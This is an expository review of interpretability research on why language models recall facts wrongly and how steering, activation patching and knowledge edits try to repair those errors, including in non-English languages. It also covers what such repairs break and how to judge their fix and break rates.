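The margin counts only one spelling of the right answer, which can be misleading. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12% and another way of starting the right answer 13%. These total about half, but the model began its answer with "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had 31%.

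Ruscio and Thompson also split the margin into two parts. The baseline is the margin the same two tokens would have if the final state were the average over all 500 prompts, and the remainder is specific to the question. In the eight main models, the baseline was negative for 67% to 82% of failures, so the correct token usually trailed before the question-specific part was added. The baseline correlated with how common the tokens are in ordinary text (r of about 0.5 to 0.57).

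This suggests that models choose wrong answers because they favour common tokens. The matching repair removes the direction associated with token frequency from the final state. In the Qwen3 models, this corrected about 1% of failures, while removing a random direction corrected 1.5% to 2.7%. A preference for common tokens may still contribute to many errors, but removing it almost never corrects them.

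### Setting support to its usual level

The main edit changes the final state x, from which the model computes the logits. Let n be the length of the right token's vector in the output matrix and u the direction in which it points, scaled to length 1. The support for the right answer is how far x extends in that direction:

p = x · u

The logit of the right answer is then pn. Ruscio and Thompson set the support to a target T, the median support for the right answer on questions that the model got right:

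x_new = x + (T − p)u

This raises the right answer's logit from pn to Tn. It can also change the rival's logit, because the two output vectors may point in partly the same direction. If z_b is the rival's original logit and c is the overlap between u and the rival's output vector, the new logit is z_b + (T − p)c. The difference between the rival's new logit and the right answer's is

e = z_b + (T − p)c − Tn

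The edit fails whenever e is above zero.

Suppose the rival's logit is 12, the support for the right answer is 8, the target is 14 and n is 1. The edit raises the right answer's logit by 6, from 8 to 14. With an overlap of 0.2, the rival's logit rises by 6 × 0.2 to 13.2, so e is −0.8 and the right answer wins. With an overlap of 0.4, the rival's logit rises to 14.4, so e is +0.4 and the rival stays ahead.

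Rearranging the formula gives the target at which the two tokens tie:

T = (z_b − pc) / (n − c)

In the example, this is 13.0 for an overlap of 0.2 and about 14.7 for an overlap of 0.4, so a target of 15 would correct both errors. As long as c is smaller than n, some target will put the right answer ahead of its rival on any prompt, whatever went wrong earlier in the model.

### Most first tokens recovered

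With the median target, the edit recovered the right first token in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures in the eight main models. An edit of the same size in a random direction recovered at most 0.6%.

The recovery rate depended heavily on the target, which set the strength of the push. For the same errors in Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 31.9% when the target was the 25th percentile of support in successful runs, 83.0% at the median and 96.5% at the 75th percentile.

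When Ruscio and Thompson instead set the rival answer's support to its typical level in successful runs and left the right answer's support unchanged, they recovered only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. Failed runs therefore differ from successful ones mainly in having weaker support for the right answer. This difference is partly a selection effect, because a run counts as a success only if the right answer had enough support to win.

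In the Qwen3 models, the edit recovered from 47.0% of failures in the smallest model to 85.4% in the largest. It recovered no failure with e above zero, which follows from the algebra alone. In each model, one to ten failures with e at or below zero also went unrecovered, presumably because a third token scored highest.

### Why random directions fail

The two edits are not comparable, so the gap between 83% and 0.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher has to know the right answer to compute the direction u. In the example above, moving the final state by 6 along u adds exactly 6 to the right answer's logit.

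Llama-3.1-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a random direction typically overlaps with a given token's output vector by only about one part in 64. A random edit of length 6 would raise or lower the correct answer's logit by roughly 0.1, but the logit needs to rise by 4. Random edits would therefore fail even if the model had stored nothing about the question.

This is the simplest form of answer insertion. The random control shows only that the researchers inserted the right token, not that the model had come close to recalling the fact. A stricter control would push equally hard towards a wrong answer of the same type, such as "Melbourne". If the model then began its answer with "Melbourne" about as often as the original edit made it begin with "Canberra", this kind of edit could produce either city, regardless of which is correct.

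Raising the correct answer's support to the level typical of successful runs shows that the competing answers in most failures are not unusually strong, since that level of support would be enough to outrank them. It does not explain why the correct answer's support was weak.

Answer insertion can also happen when researchers don't compute a direction from the answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this in a reasoning task where models had to output a label such as "contradiction" or "entailment". When the correct label was "contradiction", the models' wrong answers were nearly always "entailment". A steering vector built from the difference between successes and failures on these items therefore mostly captured the choice between these two labels. Adding it could raise the models' accuracy on these items without improving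 their reasoning.

### Answers readable in the middle layers

Errors might be easier to correct when a model has the right answer in its middle layers and loses it later than when the answer never appears. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by decoding the middle layers in three ways: with the logit lens, a version of it tuned to the model, and a trained probe. They compared the right token with decoys from the same relation, so that a general preference for city names on a question about a city would not count as decoding the answer.

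The logit lens recovered the right answer in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of failures. Some of these results may be due to chance. In the Qwen3 models, the trained probe recovered the right answer in 25% to 28% of failures, but a probe trained on shuffled labels also recovered it in 12% to 14%.

They then paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar selection margin. The edit recovered a smaller share of the readable failures in all 16 comparisons (eight models, each with the logit lens and the probe), though the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only nine. In Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens, the edit recovered 75.2% of the readable failures and 91.5% of their unreadable partners.

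The design of the edit explains much of this. At the same margin, a readable failure tends to have more support for the right answer, so its rival usually has a higher logit too. The edit sets the right answer's logit to the same target whether or not the failure is readable, so the right answer is less likely to beat the stronger rival. The table continues the earlier example, with a target of 14 and an overlap of 0.2.

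| Failure (invented numbers) | Right answer before | Rival before | Right answer after | Rival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 8 | 12 | 14 | 13.2 |
| Readable | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14.8 |

The right answer trails by 4 in both failures, but the edit adds 6 in the first and only 4 in the second. Measurements in the Qwen3 models partly fit this account. Readable failures had 0.7 to 1.7 units more support for the right answer than unreadable ones with similar margins. Support for the rival did not clearly differ, so differences in output vector length probably matter too.

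The lower recovery rate reflects how much the edit adds and what it has to overcome, so it isn't evidence that readable answers are harder for the model to recall. The high recovery rate for unreadable failures doesn't mean that the model had those answers somewhere else, because the edit supplied them.

Another experiment removed the right answer's direction from the layer where it was strongest under the logit lens. In 60 readable failures per model, this lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits on average, while removing an equal amount in a random direction changed it by at most about 0.05. The readable signal therefore reaches the output. But the residual stream carries whatever a layer adds directly to the final state, so removing this direction would lower the right answer's logit even if no later component used the signal. The random direction is again a weak control, because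 it hardly overlaps with the answer's direction.

### A state normalized twice

Reading an answer from a vector requires repeating the model's final steps exactly. Before computing the logits, these models rescale the final residual stream and multiply each number by a learned weight. In an earlier version of the study, Ruscio and Thompson applied this step to states that had already been through it.

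As an example with invented numbers, suppose the state is (2, 1) and the learned weights are 1 and 1.5. After weighting, the first number is the score for "Canberra" and the second is the score for "Sydney". Applying the weights once gives (2, 1.5), so "Canberra" scores higher, but applying them twice gives (2, 2.25), so "Sydney" scores higher. The example leaves out the rescaling because it changes both numbers by the same factor and so doesn't affect which is larger.

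Comparing the logits computed from the saved state with the model's own logits exposes the error. In the Qwen3 models, the old procedure gave the same top token as the model in 0% to 34% of cases, and the corrected one did so in 98% to 100%. The remaining disagreements were exact ties. Correcting the mistake reversed one of the earlier conclusions. Any study that decodes or edits final states can run this check in minutes. Without it, the study may report which token was ahead in a computation that differs from the model's.

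### The first token and the rest of the answer

Recovering the first token usually didn't produce the right answer. When Ruscio and Thompson edited the first step and let the models continue unaided, the eight main models got 30.5% to 38.0% of the full answers right. Results for Qwen3 were similar.

| Qwen3 model | First token recovered | Full answer right | Full answer right without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
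| 0.6B | 46.8% | 20.7% | 3.7% |
| 1.7B | 56.2% | 22.1% | 1.5% |
| 4B | 75.3% | 34.4% | 2.2% |
| 8B | 72.9% | 29.6% | 3.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 37.1% | 5.0% |

The last column controls for another part of the procedure, the restriction of the first choice to content tokens (roughly, tokens that could begin a real answer). This restriction alone corrected a few answers.

Some recovered tokens begin more than one name. If the edit makes a model write "Adam" when the answer is Adam Smith, the model may continue with "Levine". In other cases, only one answer to that type of question began with the recovered token, and the model still completed it wrongly.

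The edit acts after the last layer, so it can change only which token the model outputs. The model then continues exactly as it would if a researcher had typed that token. The full-answer figures therefore measure whether a model can finish an answer given its beginning, and they provide little evidence about any internal component.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this directly in a separate 2026 paper, also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They started the response with the first token of the right answer and let the model write the rest. In 16 models, this corrected 21.6% to 48.6% of errors on answers at least two tokens long. They excluded one-token answers because the first token would have been the whole answer.

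Some of these corrections are lucky guesses, because the first token is also a hint. A model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris even if it has not stored the fact. The token "Can" would be a strong hint for Australia's capital, Canberra.

Sok and colleagues used several controls to separate hints from knowledge. Typing a random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. In two Llama models, typing the model's most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. These results show that a correction depends on which token the researchers type. But an answer that begins wrongly has almost no chance of being right, so typing a wrong token was bound to do worse.

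A fairer control compared how confidently the models continued from right and wrong first tokens. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question with the first token of its own correct answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's. They also matched the two tokens on the probability the model had assigned them. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about as often with the wrong token (78%) as with the right one (74%). But it continued the right one more confidently in 66.7% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the other three models, the figure was 60% to 65%. The models therefore seem to contain some information about these answers beyond the hint, though the difference is modest.

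Given 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B solved some of its failed questions at least once. Typing the first token corrected 59.9% of the errors on these questions, but only 26.6% of the errors on questions the model never solved. Both groups received the same kind of hint, so the difference also suggests that many corrections in the first group drew on facts the model had learned.

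First tokens can also be misleading when nobody has intervened on the model. Yeom and colleagues looked for wrong answers where the model had put at least 20% of its probability on tokens that could begin the right answer. These made up 16% to 47% of errors in nine instruction-tuned models, with higher shares in larger models. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong. Yeom and colleagues describe the right answer as available in such cases, which may be too generous, because probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was going to name Adam Levine.

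### States from a wording that works

Ruscio and Thompson's better test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same fact in different words, where the model succeeds on one and fails on the other. Jiang and colleagues also compared wordings this way, which avoids the differences in popularity that distort comparisons of known and unknown facts. Ruscio and Thompson also copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, always at the last position.

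One version of the experiment copied the residual stream as it entered the last quarter of the layers, then let those layers compute as usual. A control copied it from a successful run about a different fact. Other versions copied only the outputs of particular blocks. The table gives the range across the eight main models, measured by whether the correct first token ranked first.

| Copied from the successful run | Same fact | Different fact |
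|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the late layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
| Late MLP outputs only | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
| Late attention outputs only | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |
| All late attention and MLP outputs | 64.7–100% | 0–6.7% |

Copying activations is closer to a real repair than editing the final state, because the copied activations come from an ordinary run. If it succeeds, it also shows that the model's weights can produce the right token for this fact, which the final-state edit could not show.

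In the first row, the late layers usually gave the right token when they received the residual stream from a successful run. In those cases, the late layers could work properly, and the difference between the two wordings had arisen in earlier layers. The late MLP blocks therefore probably went wrong in the failed run because of their input. If so, replacing their outputs bypassed the fault without repairing it, even though it corrected at least half of the answers in every model.

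If the residual stream already favours the right token when it enters the late layers, that token can be the model's top prediction even if those layers contribute little. The result then shows that the late layers didn't prevent the right answer, but not that they helped produce it.

Late MLP outputs from the same fact did significantly better than those from a different fact in all eight models and in all five Qwen3 models. For late attention, the difference was significant in two of the eight and two of the five. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that recall at the last token relies partly on late MLP blocks, though attention in earlier layers could still have brought the attribute there.

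In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing late attention outputs recovered 35.5% of first tokens, whether the replacements came from the same fact or a different one. The replacement probably removed some of the support for the wrong answer, since outputs from an unrelated question are unlikely to have supplied the right one.

### A specific fact in no specific place

The success of a transfer depended much more on which fact the outputs came from than on which layers were copied. Copying all of the middle layers' attention and MLP outputs from the same fact recovered 38.9% to 74.2% of first tokens, and copying the early layers' outputs recovered 20.6% to 45.0%. Copying the same number of outputs from blocks scattered at random through the model recovered 42.9% to 80.0%. The late layers did significantly better than the scattered blocks in only one of the eight models.

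Copying the residual stream at the layer where the right answer was most readable was also not clearly better than copying it at another random layer in the same range. The differences ranged from 0 to 22 points, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Readability is therefore a poor guide to where a transfer will work, as causal tracing was for edits.

The samples are small, with only 18 to 45 pairs for each of the eight main models, because the models answered few facts correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In Qwen2.5-3B, late MLP outputs recovered 10 of 18 first tokens (55.6%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 75%). Results were similar for the Qwen3 models, which had 60 pairs each. Their residual stream recovered 66.7% to 90.0% when transferred from the same fact and 0% to 23.3% when transferred from a different one. These samples are enough to establish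 the large difference between same-fact and different-fact transfers, but not smaller differences between layers or models.

Like the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, these transfers cover only facts that a model already gets right in some wording.

### What a different fact controls for

Copying a state from a successful run can still amount to inserting the answer, and this risk is greatest near the output. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how added prefixes change a model's reasoning, excludes the last layer from its patching experiments because copying the state at the answer position there is close to copying the other run's logits. Copying every late attention and MLP output in PopQA comes close to this too, since it replaces everything that the last quarter of the layers adds.

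The different-fact control can't rule out answer insertion. Ruscio and Thompson took the donor (the successful run that supplies the activations) from another pair without matching the relation or the answer. A donor that was about to output "painter" would push the failed run towards "painter", so the recovery rate for such donors should be near zero if the activations only insert the donor's answer.

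A stricter control would use donor prompts that have the same answer but concern a different fact. For the failing prompt about Australia's capital, the donor could be "The National Gallery of Australia is in the city of", if the model completes it with "Canberra". If this donor corrected the error as often as a reworded question about the capital, the transfer would be carrying only the answer. If only the reworded question worked, the copied state would have to contain something about the relation between Australia and its capital.

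## Recall errors in languages other than English

A model may answer "Canberra" when asked in English for the capital of Australia, yet answer "Sydney" when asked in Japanese. Its weights contain the fact, so missing knowledge does not explain the error. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, proposed another explanation and tested it by adding the same two vectors to the model's activations for every question. Neither vector contains the answer, which is an advantage over repairs that train on the right answer or copy a state that may already encode it.

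Together, the vectors roughly doubled the model's accuracy in five languages. But one of them also corrected errors it wasn't designed to fix and improved answers to English questions, so it probably does something more general than repair the diagnosed fault.

### Recalling in English, then converting

Lu and colleagues wrote 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish), or 2,862 in all. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's main religion or the original language of a book. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly.

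One study applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually reached the top of the ranking around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that the model recalls the fact in English and then converts the answer into the language of the prompt. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* similarly found that the recall mechanisms known from English largely apply in other languages.

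On this account, an error can come from either the recall or the conversion. Lu and colleagues blamed the conversion for the 21.7% of errors in which the right English answer was the top token at layer 21, and the recall for the other 78.3%.

These shares depend heavily on the layer. The correct English answer ranked first in 225 of the 1,877 errors at layer 20 (12%), 407 at layer 21 and 957 at layer 26 (51%). The matching rule was also lenient, because it counted any token that formed part of the correct answer. At layer 27, apparently the last, the top token still matched the English answer in 43% of errors. Some of these matches may be word fragments, but in others the model may have given the correct answer in English, such as "Buddhism" in reply to a Japanese question, which is an error of language rather than fact.

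### A vector for translation

When asked directly to translate the answers, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:", Llama was right 56.1% of the time. Late MLP blocks contributed the most to both recall and translation, but their activations in the two tasks were only partly alike (an average cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern). Lu and colleagues therefore suspected that recall prompts don't fully engage the model's ability to translate.

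They built the first vector as follows:

1. Run the translation prompts and average the residual stream at the last token as it enters layer 21.
2. Do the same with the recall prompts.
3. Subtract the recall average from the translation average.
4. Add the difference to the last token at layer 21 whenever the model receives a new recall prompt.

Both averages cover all the languages and relations, so the vector specifies neither a fact nor a language. The conversion rate is the share of questions with a readable English answer that the model went on to answer correctly. The vector raised this rate from 39.56% to 67.74%.

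Those figures weight each language equally, and Chinese alone rose from 0% to 67.24%. Most of the readable answers were in French and Spanish, which started from higher rates. The published percentages imply a rise from about 50% to 69% if each question is weighted equally instead.

### A vector from worked examples

For the other type of error, Lu and colleagues tested whether the model had identified the relation in the prompt. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the last position for 43.30% of English prompts but only 32.65% of non-English ones. When five worked examples were added, the model handled non-English prompts more like English ones.

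The second vector is meant to have the same effect without the examples. One of the example prompts lists countries and their religions in question-and-answer form and ends with "Q: South Korea" and "A:". Lu and colleagues averaged the layer 3 state at the last token over many such prompts, in all the languages and relations. They then doubled this average and added it at the same layer to prompts without examples. The translation vector is a difference between two averages, but this vector comes from a single average, so it includes everything these states have in common, such as the fact that an answer comes next.

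With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19.04 percentage points on average and by up to 37.6 points in Chinese, the weakest language. The detailed results in the appendix show slightly larger gains.

### Which errors each vector corrects

If the two types of error have different causes, each vector should mainly correct its own type. The table gives averages for the five non-English languages.

| Intervention | Right English answer readable | Correct conversion | Correct final answer |
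|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 39.6% | 20.1% |
| Translation vector | 33.5% | 67.7% | 31.5% |
| Recall vector | 51.6% | 61.1% | 39.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% | 41.2% |

The translation vector was fairly selective. It raised conversion by 28 points and the share of readable English answers by only 4. But about a quarter of the additional correct answers came from questions where no correct English answer was readable.

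The recall vector raised conversion by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as it raised the share of readable answers (22 points), although Lu and colleagues had designed it only for recall. In Chinese, it raised conversion from 0% to 59%. Adding the translation vector then left conversion almost unchanged and improved final accuracy by less than two points. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conversion has a separate fault that only a translation signal can repair.

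The recall vector makes more English answers readable, so the conversion rates being compared cover different sets of questions. Sorting the errors before any intervention and then reporting how many of each type each vector corrected would avoid this problem.

Lu and colleagues also don't report how many correct answers the vectors turned into errors. In French, the recall vector lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 46.0%, a net loss of one answer in 250. As with the H-neurons, this could be the result of many corrections and about as many new errors.

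### Recall or a clearer request?

The results on English prompts fit the diagnosis least well. The recall vector raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.2%, while the translation vector lowered it to 58.9%. Being in the wrong language can't explain errors on English prompts, so the recall vector must add something that English prompts also lack.

The vector derived from the five worked examples may make the request clearer, as worked examples do. The examples worked better than the vector. Some of the prompts also needed clarifying. The English prompt about elephants breaks off after "classified as a", but the Japanese and Korean versions are complete sentences meaning "Elephants are biologically classified", so "mammal" is not a natural continuation. In the Korean prompt about the *Iliad*, the question is which language "Greek" was originally written in. A signal that a short answer should follow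 could help with prompts like these without changing how the model recalls facts.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed how large such an effect can be in a single language. They trained the small model Pythia-410M on invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y." The trained model could complete "The capital of X is" but never "- Capital of X:". They then replaced the state at the last token of the failing prompt with a state from a prompt in the trained form.

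| Change at the last token | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| State from a prompt about the same fact | 96.3% |
| State from a prompt about another capital | 95.1% |
| State from a prompt about a currency | 94.6% |
| State from a prompt about a population | 92.8% |

A random state of equal size restored nothing. Even a single direction, the difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, raised accuracy to 92.1%. Jang and colleagues computed this direction from prompts about an unspecified "value", so it contained no information about capitals.

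A vector can therefore repair recall just by changing how the model interprets the request. The recall vector in Llama could work this way, though Llama learned its facts from ordinary text and its failures may have other causes.

Lu and colleagues report no test with a random vector of equal size or a vector from an unrelated task. The unrelated-task vector would be the more useful control, and researchers could build it from worked examples of antonyms or sums in the same question-and-answer format. If it corrected as many factual errors as the recall vector, the benefit would come from the format rather than from anything specific to recalling facts.

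The best evidence for their account comes from ablation. For each relation, they found the five attention heads that mattered most on English prompts. In other languages, ablating these heads damaged performance on prompts the model had answered correctly but had little effect on prompts it had got wrong. Once they added the recall vector, ablating the same heads also damaged performance on the prompts it had got wrong. The corrected answers therefore seem to pass through heads that the model also uses in English, which supports the idea of a shared route. But worked examples had the same effect on the heads, so we can't tell from this whether the original problem was the language or an unclear request.

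Prompts have also outperformed steering vectors on a related problem. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions had several acceptable answers, as with the nationality of someone with two passports. Telling the model to take the perspective of a person from the target culture worked best overall. On new questions about everyday culture, this instruction raised the share of answers typical of that culture from 32.7% to 86.0%, while steering vectors reached 33.3%.

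### New relations, new languages and other repairs

The vectors in Llama did carry over to relations that were not used to build them. Lu and colleagues found that, on these relations, the vectors still beat a procedure that translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. This makes it unlikely that the vectors work mainly by promoting common answers, such as "mammal", from the prompts used to build them.

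On KLAR, a separate multilingual set of facts, the vectors improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 languages tested. Accuracy rose by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese, but fell in Catalan. The method also helped Qwen-2.5-3B in most languages, but not in Dutch or Vietnamese. A recall stage shared across languages would explain why the vectors help in so many of them, but so would a general signal that an answer should follow.

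Other researchers have improved multilingual recall by acting on different stages. *Lost in Multilinguality (2025)* used a linear shortcut to skip the final layers' computations, which improved both accuracy and consistency between languages. The translation vector is supposed to strengthen the late layers' effect, yet skipping the last ones also helps. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency (2025)* added the subject's English name to the prompt, which also improved both measures. That would make sense if the model had trouble recognizing the subject, a step that comes before recall and conversion. The three repairs all improve accuracy but suggest different faults, so the improvement can't be used to decide between them.

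### Edits made in one language

If languages share the component that holds a fact, editing the fact in English should also change the answer in other languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere (2025)* counts an edit as successful in another language if the model answers the translated question with the translated new answer and its answers to unrelated questions in that language stay the same.

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts from CounterFact in English in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them in five languages. They used ROME and AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to leave existing knowledge undisturbed. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, an easier standard than making it the top answer.

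ROME's formula shows how much of an English edit reaches a prompt in another language. Let k₁ be the neuron activations for the subject in English and k₂ those for the same subject in the other language. The edited block then adds α times the change it makes in English, where

α = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁

In English, α is 1 by definition.

| Language of the question | α for ROME | Success with ROME | Success with AlphaEdit |
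|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 50.8% | 97.0% |
| German | 0.212 | 72.6% | 89.6% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 49.6% | 58.7% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 46.7% | 54.1% |

The edits may have barely transferred to Hindi and Urdu, despite success rates that suggest partial transfer. A model that doesn't know a fact in Hindi could prefer the false answer about half the time without any edit. ROME delivered only 2.5% of its change to the Hindi prompts and still scored 49.6%, so the unedited model would probably have reached most of that score, though the comparison doesn't include its scores. AlphaEdit's result in German is high enough to suggest real transfer. ROME's results are hard to interpret because the edits were made at layer 20, where it did poorly even in English.

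*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar problem with 1,010 facts chosen for their importance in Chinese culture. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT in Llama-3-8B, edits made in Chinese scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English. Edits made in English scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese. English edits therefore seem to transfer better than Chinese ones.

But another editing method, PMET, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whether Hu and colleagues made the edits in Chinese or English. The score gives credit for each matching token, so an unedited model could score above zero by chance. If PMET barely changed the answers, its scores are close to the unedited model's, which would mean that MEMIT's edits did not transfer between the two languages in either direction.

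### Why an edit may not carry over

A low α is only part of the problem. Verma and colleagues also ran ROME separately in each language and compared the changes it targeted in the block's output. Most of the change for the other language was in a direction that the English edit could not produce. This missing part was 0.88 to 0.97 times as long as the English change, and choosing the best layer separately for each of 82 facts reduced that ratio only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

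They then trained layers 16 to 25 to represent the same fact more similarly across languages. In Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but ROME's success rate rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. In German, α rose from 0.212 to 0.858, but the success rate fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. The success rate rose by 12.5 points in Urdu and 5.9 points in Chinese.

The mismatch in direction doesn't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each language. ROME's optimiser searches for any vector that produces the new answer, which is a different word in Hindi than in English. That difference alone could make the two vectors point in different directions, even if the model normally looks up the fact in one shared place. Verma and colleagues also say their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layers they edit need not be the ones that retrieve the fact.

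A model could still store separate copies of a fact for different languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining (2025)* found that whether a model learns a fact depends mainly on how often the fact appears in the training text, with only limited transfer between languages. If a model learned Australia's capital separately from English and Japanese text, editing the English copy could leave the Japanese one unchanged.

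### What transfer can and can't establish

Suppose a repair changes the answer to the English question about Australia's capital from "Sydney" to "Canberra". A researcher then applies the same repair, unchanged, to a Japanese version of the question that the model also gets wrong. If the model now gives the Japanese name for Canberra, the repair has affected something that both languages use, and can't have worked only by raising the score of the English token. Rewording the question in English can't rule out that explanation, and neither can testing in French or German, where the city's name is also "Canberra".

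However, successful transfer would not show that the shared component caused the error. If the repair inserted a signal for Canberra into the middle layers, the late layers could convert it into Japanese whatever had gone wrong earlier. The researcher would also need to check, as with reworded questions, that the model still names Sydney as Australia's largest city.

If the repair doesn't transfer, the two languages may still share a recall mechanism. The repair may have changed an early component that processes only English text, or it may have been too weak to overcome a larger logit gap between the two cities on the Japanese prompt. It may also have restored recall in both languages without fixing a separate fault in converting the answer into Japanese. In that case, the logit lens should show "Canberra" in the middle layers on the Japanese prompt, even though the model still answers "Sydney".

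## What repairs break

Many repairs have harmful side effects, which a fix rate alone doesn't measure. For example, the translation vector made Llama's English answers slightly worse. These effects determine whether a repair is worth using. They are also evidence about the diagnosis, because an intervention that corrects one fault and does nothing else should not change right answers.

### Kinds of damage

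Suppose a repair makes a model name Canberra as Australia's capital. The table shows what else could go wrong and how researchers usually check.

| What can break | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same subject | Australia's largest city becomes "Canberra" | Share of earlier right answers that stay right |
| Similar subjects | Canada's capital becomes "Canberra" | Whether the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one |
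| Logical consequences | The model still says that Australia's capital is on the coast | Accuracy on questions whose answers follow from the new fact |
| Fluency | "Canberra Canberra Canberra" | Entropy of the generated text, which falls when the text repeats itself |
| Refusals | The model declines a harmless question | Prompts labelled by whether the model should answer |
| General ability | The model gets worse at reading or maths | Standard benchmarks before and after |

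CounterFact's measure of damage to similar subjects can miss a lot. For an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, it uses prompts about other things in Seattle and counts an answer as preserved if "Seattle" is more probable than "Paris". The answer would still count as preserved if "Seattle" fell from 60% to 5% and "Paris" rose to 4%.

Many test questions also concern facts the model never knew, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Before any edit, Llama-3-8B's answers agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of 2,000 questions that ZsRE uses to test specificity. The usual token-matching score was 40.6% on the questions where the answers agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely reflected whether the model knew the fact.

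They propose comparing the model with its own earlier output instead. If p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit and q(t) is its probability afterwards, the change is

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

D is zero if nothing has changed. In the Seattle example, the term for "Seattle" alone adds 0.6 × log(0.60/0.05), or about 1.5. But D also rises when answers improve, so researchers still need to check which answers are right.

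### The break-even accuracy

Let A be the model's accuracy before the repair, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The repair corrects a share f of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − A of the total, and spoils a share b of the right ones. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − A)f − Ab

This is positive only if

A < f / (f + b)

A repair that corrects the same share of errors and breaks the same share of right answers in two models can help the weaker model and harm the stronger one, because the stronger model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

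In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tripled the output of ten attention heads and halved the output of three MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-7B. This repair corrected 4.4% of the model's wrong answers and broke 3.5% of its right ones. At these rates, the repair would lower the accuracy of any model that is already right more than about 56% of the time (4.4 / 7.9). A model that is right 80% of the time would gain 0.9 percentage points from corrections and lose 2.8 points from new errors, a net loss of 1.9 points.

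The model in this study chose actions on websites from a list in its prompt, and an action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list, so these errors are not failures of recall. A "fixed" action is one that exists on the page, even if it is a poor choice. About 67% of the original actions were valid, and the repair would have lowered that share by about 0.9 points. The paper nevertheless gives this repair a score of +0.8, because it ranks repairs by f − b, the percentage of invalid actions fixed minus the percentage of valid actions broken. That score is certain to have the same sign as the change in the valid share only when half the original actions are valid.

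The best repair of this type, which tripled all the heads in layer 22 and halved three MLP blocks, fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. It would have raised the share of valid actions by about 1.3 points. It would break even if about 79% of actions were valid before the repair.

The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions where the repair is active. If a classifier switched on the first repair only for questions that the model gets right 40% of the time, and the two rates stayed the same, accuracy on those questions would rise by 1.2 points.

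Published success rates are often not fix rates in this sense. Yu and colleagues' repair of Llama-2 would break even at about 91% on its published scores, but they measured corrections on rewordings of the questions they had trained on. The mismatch is larger for an edit to a single fact. If a model knows 50,000 facts, and an edit corrects one error but spoils 0.01% of the right answers, the edit has a success rate of 100% even though the model gains one fact and loses five.

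### Facts connected to the edited one

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts within two steps of an edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should still give the same name for Prince's mother, list Prince as a sibling of the new sibling, and include the new name when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The researchers counted only successful edits and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge.

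After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 37.6% of questions about unrelated attributes of the same subject, all of which it had answered correctly before. Pan and colleagues found almost the same rate in GPT-J. Accuracy was 26.5% on logical consequences of the edit and about 38% on questions that combined the edit with another fact. The edits carried over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

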